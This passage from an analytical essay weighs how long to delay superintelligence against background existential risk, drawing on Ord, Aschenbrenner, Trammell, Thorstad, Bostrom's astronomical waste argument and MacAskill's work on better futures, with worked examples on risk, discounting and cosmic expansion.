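Together they come to about 0.09 per cent a year, close to the 0.1 per cent in the worked example, but more than half of that comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, for which there is hardly any evidence. Nuclear war, the danger most people would name first, contributes about a hundredth of the total. A catastrophe that killed billions would be existential only if it left the survivors unable to rebuild. *Extinction of the human species* argues similarly that, to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the different environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

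Ord says his figures give only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. MichaelA doubts that anyone can know even the order of magnitude. A threefold error would greatly change the best wait in the 72-year example. A background risk of 0.3 per cent would shorten it to about 21 years, and one of 0.03 per cent would lengthen it to about 130.

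In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judges that the risk from nuclear war has risen since he wrote *The Precipice*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026, with no option to renew it again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, has also stopped funding it. But Ord still knows of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could cause extinction. He thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen, partly because countries are emitting less carbon than the worst scenarios assumed and partly because scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds.

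Other people's numbers differ widely. Participants in an informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100, while MacAskill has put the existential risk this century at about 1 per cent. Both figures include AI, so neither is an estimate of *h*. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

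When people estimate many dangers with large errors and then focus on the ones that look worst, they tend to pick those they have overestimated. This could inflate any of the larger figures in Ord's table. It could also inflate the estimate for AI, which is on the other side of the calculation and is usually the highest. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't base decisions on forecasts of extinction from AI. If so, they can't rely on *p*\* either, because following the rule means launching at a level of risk that nobody can measure.

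A background risk of roughly 0.1 per cent a year is therefore a reasonable figure for worked examples, but it is little more than an informed guess. At that rate, the added risk is a strong reason not to delay for several centuries, but a much weaker reason not to delay for ten years, which would add about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

### The time of perils

Some writers think the background risk is high now but will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described this "time of perils", in which people have become powerful enough to destroy themselves before learning to control that power. Parfit and Ord hold similar views. If they are right, faster growth might get humanity through the dangerous period sooner, and delaying AI might prolong it.

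In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason to expect such a period. Poor people have urgent uses for money, so they accept dangerous technologies that make them richer. As they get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their welfare and their lives become more valuable to them, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner concludes that faster growth increases the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and that even a short period of stagnation could do lasting harm. He acknowledges that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

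*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops the argument in a model where the yearly risk depends on the level of technology. The total risk is the yearly risk added up over time, so a civilisation that passes through a dangerous stage twice as fast faces half the risk there. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and moving faster does no additional harm. A world that stopped at today's technology would face today's risk every year until a catastrophe happened.

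In their main simulation, the yearly risk is now 0.1 per cent, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's long-run chance of survival in the simulation is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, ten years in which all technology stood still would lower humanity's chance of survival by slightly less than 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence carried a separate transition risk of 20 per cent, lowering that risk to 19.2 per cent would make up for the whole standstill. Someone can therefore accept this model and still support a ten-year pause, provided that safety researchers reduce the transition risk by at least that much.

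A ban on superintelligence also differs from a general standstill. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider what happens when every technology speeds up together, and say their results are not an argument against regulating the use of dangerous technologies. They also examine cases where the danger comes from developing a technology instead of having it. Superintelligence resembles one such case, in which each new technology is a single gamble, as in Russian roulette. Speed may then make no difference to the total risk, and stopping altogether is the safest choice.

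But stopping technological progress is perfectly safe only if no dangerous technology exists already. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once any risky technology exists, further progress can reduce total risk by bringing safety technologies sooner and making people willing to pay more for safety. They find that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

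The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Ord put the total risk, including AI, at one in six over a century. If the risk stayed that high in every later century, humanity would survive about five more centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk would add only one. Reducing today's risk has enormous value only if later centuries are much safer.

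Thorstad finds none of the arguments for such a fall in risk convincing, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an outline of a later paper of his. One argument is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but he says nobody has stated this precisely, and he finds that two ways of doing so don't make a compelling case. He also objects that in Aschenbrenner's original model the danger grows with consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model makes the danger depend on technology, which they believe answers the criticism.

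A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks Thorstad is too pessimistic about how low the risk could go. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would leave humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years, and the commenter finds that prediction absurd. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* criticizes Aschenbrenner's work but defends part of it, arguing that a fairly simple economic model can produce a time of perils without a long list of special assumptions about future inventions.

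Rich societies may not spend enough on safety. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's work objects that countries develop dangerous technology to keep up with rivals, however rich their citizens are. Ord writes that many people working on biosecurity expected governments to spend heavily on pandemic preparation after Covid and then lose interest, but in Britain and the United States spending was disappointing from the start.

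Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that severe policy failures could reverse their conclusion. In their example, the yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>, where *t* is time and the divisor represents safety measures that improve independently of technology. The total risk is finite if technology grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, so humanity may survive, but it is infinite if technology grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, which makes catastrophe certain. Wei Dai fears that philosophy and strategy will lag behind other fields in roughly this way. If he is right, faster growth in everything else could make the dangerous period worse.

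### Making the wait safer

Advocates of caution can answer that people don't need superintelligence to reduce the background risk. Ord describes several technologies that would protect against pandemics. Laboratories can already sequence all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater, which could reveal a new virus before anyone recognises its symptoms. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could slow its spread through offices and schools. These measures work against both natural and engineered germs, and research on them doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Scientists also produced several Covid vaccines within a year, although vaccines had typically taken decades to develop.

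If such measures halved the background risk in the 72-year example, from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, the best wait would grow to about 105 years, and the chance of success would rise from 89 per cent to 93 per cent. Protecting people from pandemics therefore makes a delay safer and more useful. It would be worth doing even if superintelligence arrived next year, so both sides have reason to support it. But after the weak response to Covid, it isn't safe to assume that governments will use a delay in this way.

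People who argue for haste should leave AI out of the background risk, *h*, because a pause that holds would remove much of the danger from AI while it lasted. AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk of one in six, since he gives it a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Using his full total as the background risk would shorten the recommended wait in the example from about 77 years to about 44.

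Even a successful launch might not end the danger. An obedient superintelligence could help a dictator take over the world, and rival governments could use theirs to design new weapons. MichaelA points out that an AI might follow the values people believe they have instead of the values they would hold after reflection. The timing model leaves out these risks because its premise is that an aligned system brings lasting safety.

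If these later dangers are the same whenever people launch, they don't change the best launch date, for the same reason that a constant chance of philosophical error doesn't. They matter more if a delay would let people reduce them, for example by agreeing on who may control such a system. They also weaken the case against a permanent ban, because launching would provide less of the safety described in step 4.

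### Pausing on the brink

Much of the danger during a pause depends on what people have built before it begins. AI that falls just short of superintelligence might be able to help terrorists design a virus but not to stop them. Bostrom also worries about swarms of autonomous drones, damage to politics and public knowledge, and a war between powers that see how much is at stake. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time general AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, which he considers a reason to keep a late pause short.

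Ord sees a version of this problem in language models, which make it easier for people with little training to learn how to engineer pathogens. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but the chance that someone will try grows as more people become able to.

A late pause could still be worthwhile if safety work is faster by then. In the timing model, the highest possible chance of success depends only on the starting risk and the ratio of the yearly background risk (*h*) to the rate at which safety work lowers the transition risk (*g*). Suppose nearly superintelligent tools raise the background risk from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year. If safety work still lowers the transition risk by only 2 per cent a year, launching at once is best. If working with the real system raises that rate to 10 per cent, the best wait is about 14 years, and the chance of success is again 89 per cent. People who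 expect AI to greatly speed up both safety research and philosophy can therefore accept a more dangerous world during the pause, but only for a short time.

A pause can also increase the risks it is meant to reduce. Bostrom warns that if computers and algorithms keep improving while developers are barred from training larger systems, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, without giving people a chance to adapt to the stages in between. The transition risk would then rise during the wait, making *g* negative. Countries might also accuse each other of violating an agreement to pause, which could make war more likely.

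An earlier pause would avoid some of the dangers from nearly superintelligent tools, because fewer of those tools would exist. Governments that pause later can reduce these risks by restricting harmful uses as well as new training. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block requests for help with pathogens or withdraw the model. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and governments can't recall those copies by pausing later.

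## Astronomical waste and the far future

Humanity could lose a great deal from a long delay even if it survives. While people deliberate, stars burn energy that nobody uses, and distant galaxies move out of reach. On an impersonal view, this loss could be larger than all the deaths and suffering during the wait. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss but concluded that people who care about it should prioritize safety over speed.

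### Counting the lives that never happen

The estimate begins with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which Bostrom takes to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Engineers have outlined planet-sized computers that could use one star's energy to perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. A human brain performs roughly 10<sup>17</sup> or fewer. The rest is arithmetic:

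1. One star could support 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds at a time.
2. All 10<sup>13</sup> stars together could support 10<sup>38</sup>.
3. If each life lasts about a century, a century of delay loses about 10<sup>38</sup> lives.
4. A century has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10<sup>29</sup>.

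For readers who doubt that software could be a person, he repeats the calculation with biological humans. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives.

Both figures leave out most of the universe. According to the EA Forum, Bostrom has elsewhere estimated that humanity could eventually reach 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> stars, enough for about 10<sup>35</sup> biological lives or 10<sup>58</sup> digital ones. His argument requires only that the numbers be huge.

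The argument assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, and that a person's welfare doesn't count for less just because many other happy people exist or because the person lives later. Someone who accepts the argument needn't be a utilitarian, since friendship, knowledge and beauty could also exist on a far larger scale.

### Why the waste favours safety

By these figures, avoiding an existential catastrophe matters more than speed, even though settling the supercluster one second sooner would add 10<sup>29</sup> lives. A catastrophe would prevent all of those future lives, whereas a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of a future that could last for billions of years. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

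The rule is easy to derive. Let *P* be the chance that a launch today leads to a good future, and let *L* be the number of years for which the resources last. If every year of using them is equally valuable, launching now is worth *P* × *L*. Waiting *T* years raises the chance of success by Δ*p* but leaves only *L* − *T* years, so it is worth (*P* + Δ*p*) × (*L* − *T*). Waiting is better when

*T* < *L* × Δ*p* / (*P* + Δ*p*).

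If the resources last a billion years and waiting raises the chance of success from 80 to 81 per cent, the limit is about 12 million years. The table shows the limit for other improvements, again starting from 80 per cent.

| Gain in the chance of success | Longest delay worth having |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points (certain success) | 200 million years |
| 1 point | 12 million years |
| 0.01 points | 125,000 years |
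| 0.0001 points | 1,250 years |
| None | none |

The gain from delaying advanced AI must be reduced by the chance that a war or plague destroys civilisation during the wait. If that background risk is near the usual estimates, delay would stop being worthwhile after centuries, long before the loss of stars to the delay mattered.

An endless delay is also never justified under the formula. If *T* equals *L*, nothing remains to use, and even a perfect launch would be worth as little as extinction. Step 2 of the objection is that humanity will never resolve the philosophy or never know that it has. Someone with an impersonal view who accepts this step must therefore regard the resolution standard as a near-total loss.

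People who are unsure about step 2 face a gamble. Suppose philosophers have a chance *s* of eventually meeting the standard, in which case the launch is certain to succeed. If they never meet it, nobody ever launches. Ignoring the length of the wait and the background risk, adopting the standard is worth *s* × *L* and launching immediately is worth *P* × *L*. With *P* at 80 per cent, people should adopt the standard only if they are more than 80 per cent confident that philosophy can be finished and that people will recognise when it is.

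If the rule had an expiry date that let people launch after a million years whether or not the philosophers had succeeded, failure would use up only a thousandth of the future. The required confidence would then fall from 80 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. A million-year expiry date is unrealistic, but the example shows that, for someone who cares about the far future, most of the harm in the strict standard comes from its having no expiry date.

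### Galaxies moving out of reach

*L* is a crude measure of what delay uses up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a more exact one based on the expansion of space. Groups of galaxies are moving apart at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today can reach only the roughly 20 billion galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. The radius of this region, measured on a scale that leaves out the expansion, shrinks by about one light year every year.

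Since the volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, the region loses about 3 / 16.5 billion of its volume a year, or roughly one part in five billion. Each year of delay therefore puts about three galaxies out of reach. The table shows Ord's figures for longer delays as the share of these galaxies that people could still reach.

| Years of delay | Share still within reach |
|---|---|
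| One million | 99.98% |
| Ten million | 99.8% |
| A hundred million | 98% |
| One billion | 80% |
| Ten billion | 20% |
| 150 billion | only about 55 galaxies |

Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but Ord thinks the proportion usually matters more. A year of delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, the speed of spacecraft or the quality of what people eventually build by even one part in five billion. By this measure, an improvement from 80 to 81 per cent would justify waiting about 60 million years, five times the limit in the earlier example. MacAskill's indifference to a million-year delay makes sense on these figures, because such a delay would put only one galaxy in five thousand out of reach.

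Ord's account also weakens the concern that suns are wasting their energy. A star turns less than 0.1 per cent of its mass into light over its life, while matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If a civilisation learned to use that energy, the starlight it had missed would hardly matter.

Computers might even do more with the same energy if they started later, because erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe cools as it expands. A civilisation that wanted to run as many minds as possible might settle the galaxies early and then leave them idle for hundreds of billions of years. Other researchers question whether this would work. If it did, a delay on Earth would postpone most of Bostrom's 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second without preventing them, and the lasting loss would be the galaxies that nobody reached in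 time.

All this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this isn't settled. If the acceleration stops, the limits could be very different.

### A surviving future with little value

The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase to mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion into space, rather than from a delayed one. Advocates of caution worry about flawed expansion because a civilisation could avoid extinction and spread across galaxies, yet still miss nearly everything of value.

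In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe this century from the value of the future if it does. For illustration, he puts the chance of survival at 80% and the value of a surviving future at 10% of the best humanity could feasibly achieve. He says his own views are close to this, though he thinks survival is somewhat more likely and the value somewhat lower. On these illustrative numbers, removing every risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as feasible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

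In *What We Owe the Future*, he expected that if humanity survived, the future would achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, reports that new arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and that further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. Nobody can check such an estimate against experience, and a change this large suggests that more arguments could change it again.

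*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives reasons for a low figure. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness on Earth and perhaps beyond it. War has ended, nature is flourishing and animals hardly suffer. Most people would be delighted with this future, but it would be a failure on several moral views. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a utopia around one star has almost no value compared with one that fills 20 billion galaxies.

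A vast future can still go badly. People might fill the galaxies with digital minds that enjoy constant bliss but have no knowledge, friendship or freedom. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters would call this nearly perfect, but someone who values the other things would call it a catastrophe. A mistake about population ethics could be equally serious, because one theory favours vast numbers of modestly happy people and another favours fewer people with much better lives.

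Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors instead of their sum. Suppose there are five, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all of them is worth 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1, the value drops to less than 0.07. If all five scores are random, the average future is worth about 0.03. In this model, one philosophical error could ruin an otherwise excellent future, but that result follows from assuming that the factors multiply. If they were added instead, the same error would remove less than a fifth of the value.

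People in an imperfect future would not necessarily be miserable. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren. Such a future might be today's world without its suffering.

If MacAskill is roughly right, the case for waiting for philosophy becomes much stronger. Suppose that launching now gives an 80 per cent chance of survival, and that survival would achieve 10 per cent of the possible value. The expected value of launching now is then 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Philosophical work that raised the share of value achieved from 10 to 11 per cent would increase this expected value by a tenth, which by the earlier formula would justify a delay of up to 90 million years.

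The strict standard also looks like a better gamble. If solved philosophy led reliably to the best future, people would need to be only about 8 per cent confident that they could solve it, instead of 80 per cent. But people may know what is best and not do it. If they acted on the answers only half the time, and otherwise wasted the future, the required confidence would double to 16 per cent. A rule that let people drop the requirement would still be better than one that didn't.

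MacAskill does not draw the strict conclusion. He thinks it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve surviving futures, and considers this the strongest argument against his approach. A delay that doesn't raise the 10 per cent is worth nothing, however much room there is for improvement. In the near term, he aims for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions by careful reflection. Humanity could reach it without settling which future is best.

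### Getting most of the value without settled philosophy

Some people expect a good future to be fairly easy to reach once humanity survives and becomes rich. On one such view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", what matters is that people can live the lives they want, so freedom and abundance are nearly enough. A common-sense utopia would then achieve most of the possible value, and an exact theory of welfare would add little. If superintelligence would bring abundance and leave people free, someone who holds this view has no reason to delay it for philosophy.

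Others hope that people will converge on the right values after the launch. Much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, which superintelligent advisers could correct. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought even a global dictator would probably work out what is best and do it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this. People with different theories of welfare agree today because health and money are useful for almost everything. Once technology lets them pursue pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences directly, they will favour very different lives. Wealth alone may not make people more generous either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

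They think trade is a more promising route. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got all the other galaxies, each group would have nearly everything it wanted. Nobody would have to prove before the launch which moral view was right. The plan could work even if only a small share of people ended up with that view, as long as they controlled enough resources to bargain with.

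However, the bargain has to happen before somebody seizes the galaxies or locks in a single set of values. It would also fail if groups could profit by threatening to create things that others find abhorrent. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people will have to "try really hard" to bring it about. They could do much of that work after the launch, with AI's help, if the launch left the decisions open. People who expect trade to work therefore have good reason to wait for fair institutions and correctable AI, but much less reason to wait for a theory of value.

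### Discounting later lives

Bostrom's rule depends on valuing a life in the distant future as much as a life today. Economists often give later benefits less weight. If value falls by 1 per cent for each year of delay, an improvement from 80 to 81 per cent justifies a delay of only about 15 months, not 12 million years. The discount rate would have to be around one part in a billion a year to justify a 12-million-year delay.

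The usual reply is that a person's date of birth doesn't change how much their pain or happiness matters. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years' time. Few people would accept this if they were deciding where to bury poison that would leak after five centuries. It makes sense to discount money, since later generations may be richer, and benefits that may never arrive, but the calculation already includes the chance of failure.

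Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting but may have trouble avoiding it if their actions could affect infinitely many people, because infinite totals are hard to compare. Someone who discounts lightly can still give priority to safety for a few years or decades, but can no longer justify delays of millions of years.

### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, leaving the supercluster empty makes nobody worse off, so the 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second don't count, whether they are lost through delay or extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody now alive could expect to use the resources of space, extinction would be terrible mainly because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person. This would put it roughly in the same class as poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but wouldn't override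 everything else.

Bostrom thought the conclusion would change if people alive today had even a 1 per cent chance of living long enough to share in those resources. They would then need humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they died. Someone with this view has to balance speed against safety, which Bostrom tries to do in detail with his 2026 models.

Defenders of the impersonal view reply that almost any large policy changes who will be born. If a government pauses AI for ten years, couples meet at different times and have different children, and after a few generations nearly everyone is someone who would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, a policy that left the world poisoned in 2300 might then harm nobody, since its victims would not have existed without it. Many people find this hard to believe, which gives them a reason to count future people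 in some way. They can do so without accepting that an empty galaxy is a tragedy on the scale Bostrom describes.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Even people who count future lives may distrust a calculation in which a small probability can outweigh almost anything. On the figures above, a gain of 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million, would justify a delay of more than a thousand years. As with the lock-in of suffering, nobody could tell whether a delay had that effect or the opposite.

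Moorhouse and MacAskill give a starker example, a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, the gamble is vastly better, because 20 billion galaxies are worth so much more than one solar system. Most people would think it insane to take the gamble.

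One way to avoid this conclusion is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. If the utopia around one star already achieved 80 per cent of the maximum, nobody would risk it for the remaining 20 per cent at those odds. Astronomical waste would also matter much less, since losing most of the galaxies would remove only a modest part of the value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find most versions of the idea that value has an upper limit unsatisfactory. A limit on the value of the whole universe would have to include alien civilisations. Humanity's contribution might be so small compared with theirs that it would never get near the limit, and each extra galaxy would add almost as much value as the first. A limit on humanity's contribution alone avoids this problem but has odd results. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of happiness, adding one utopia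 around one star could turn a worthless future into one close to the best possible.

Another response is to ignore chances below some threshold, but small risks can add up. A driver who ignored every risk below one in ten thousand would never wear a seat belt, because the risk on any single trip is smaller than that, even though the risk over a lifetime of driving is larger. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that avoids both problems.

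Advocates of caution can reply that their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, because they think a few years of work could reduce the risk from superintelligence by several percentage points. Nobody considers it fanatical to act on a chance of one in fifty. This is a good answer for a delay of years or decades, but it doesn't justify delaying many thousands of years to gain an improvement that nobody could detect.

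### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's rule assumes that a civilisation that survives the "time of perils" will last for something like a billion years. David Thorstad doubts whether that period will end, which affects the estimate of *L*, the length of the future. If every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*, the expected number of further centuries that civilisation completes is (1 − *r*)/*r*, or five when *r* is one in six. Removing the risk from this century alone adds exactly one century to that expected total, whatever *r* is.

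A percentage point of existential risk is then worth about 1 per cent of five centuries, or five years of civilisation, instead of 10 million years. That is still a great deal, but it no longer dwarfs the deaths and suffering of the present. Long delays also become much harder to justify. If the risk is one in six per century, each year of delay carries a risk of about 0.18 per cent. Improving the odds of a successful launch from 80 to 81 per cent is a relative gain of 1.25 per cent, which about seven years of delay would cancel.

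The main reply is that settling other worlds would make civilisation safer. Ord compares a civilisation with independent settlements to a species, which can survive for millions of years although each of its members dies. A plague or an asteroid that destroyed one planet would leave the others untouched. But wars and dangerous ideologies can spread between settlements that can still reach each other. Ord expects that risk to end only when the expansion of space has isolated the groups of galaxies, about 150 billion years from now. He adds that values could drift so far in the meantime that the original civilisation would in effect have been replaced.

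People can also reply that they don't have to be sure the danger will pass. If there is a 1 per cent chance that civilisation becomes safe and lasts a billion years, its expected future is about 10 million years, and reducing risk by a percentage point is worth 100,000 years. The far future then matters enormously again. But this doesn't justify a longer delay, because people would still face a one-in-six risk in every century before the launch, and seven years of waiting would still use up the gain.
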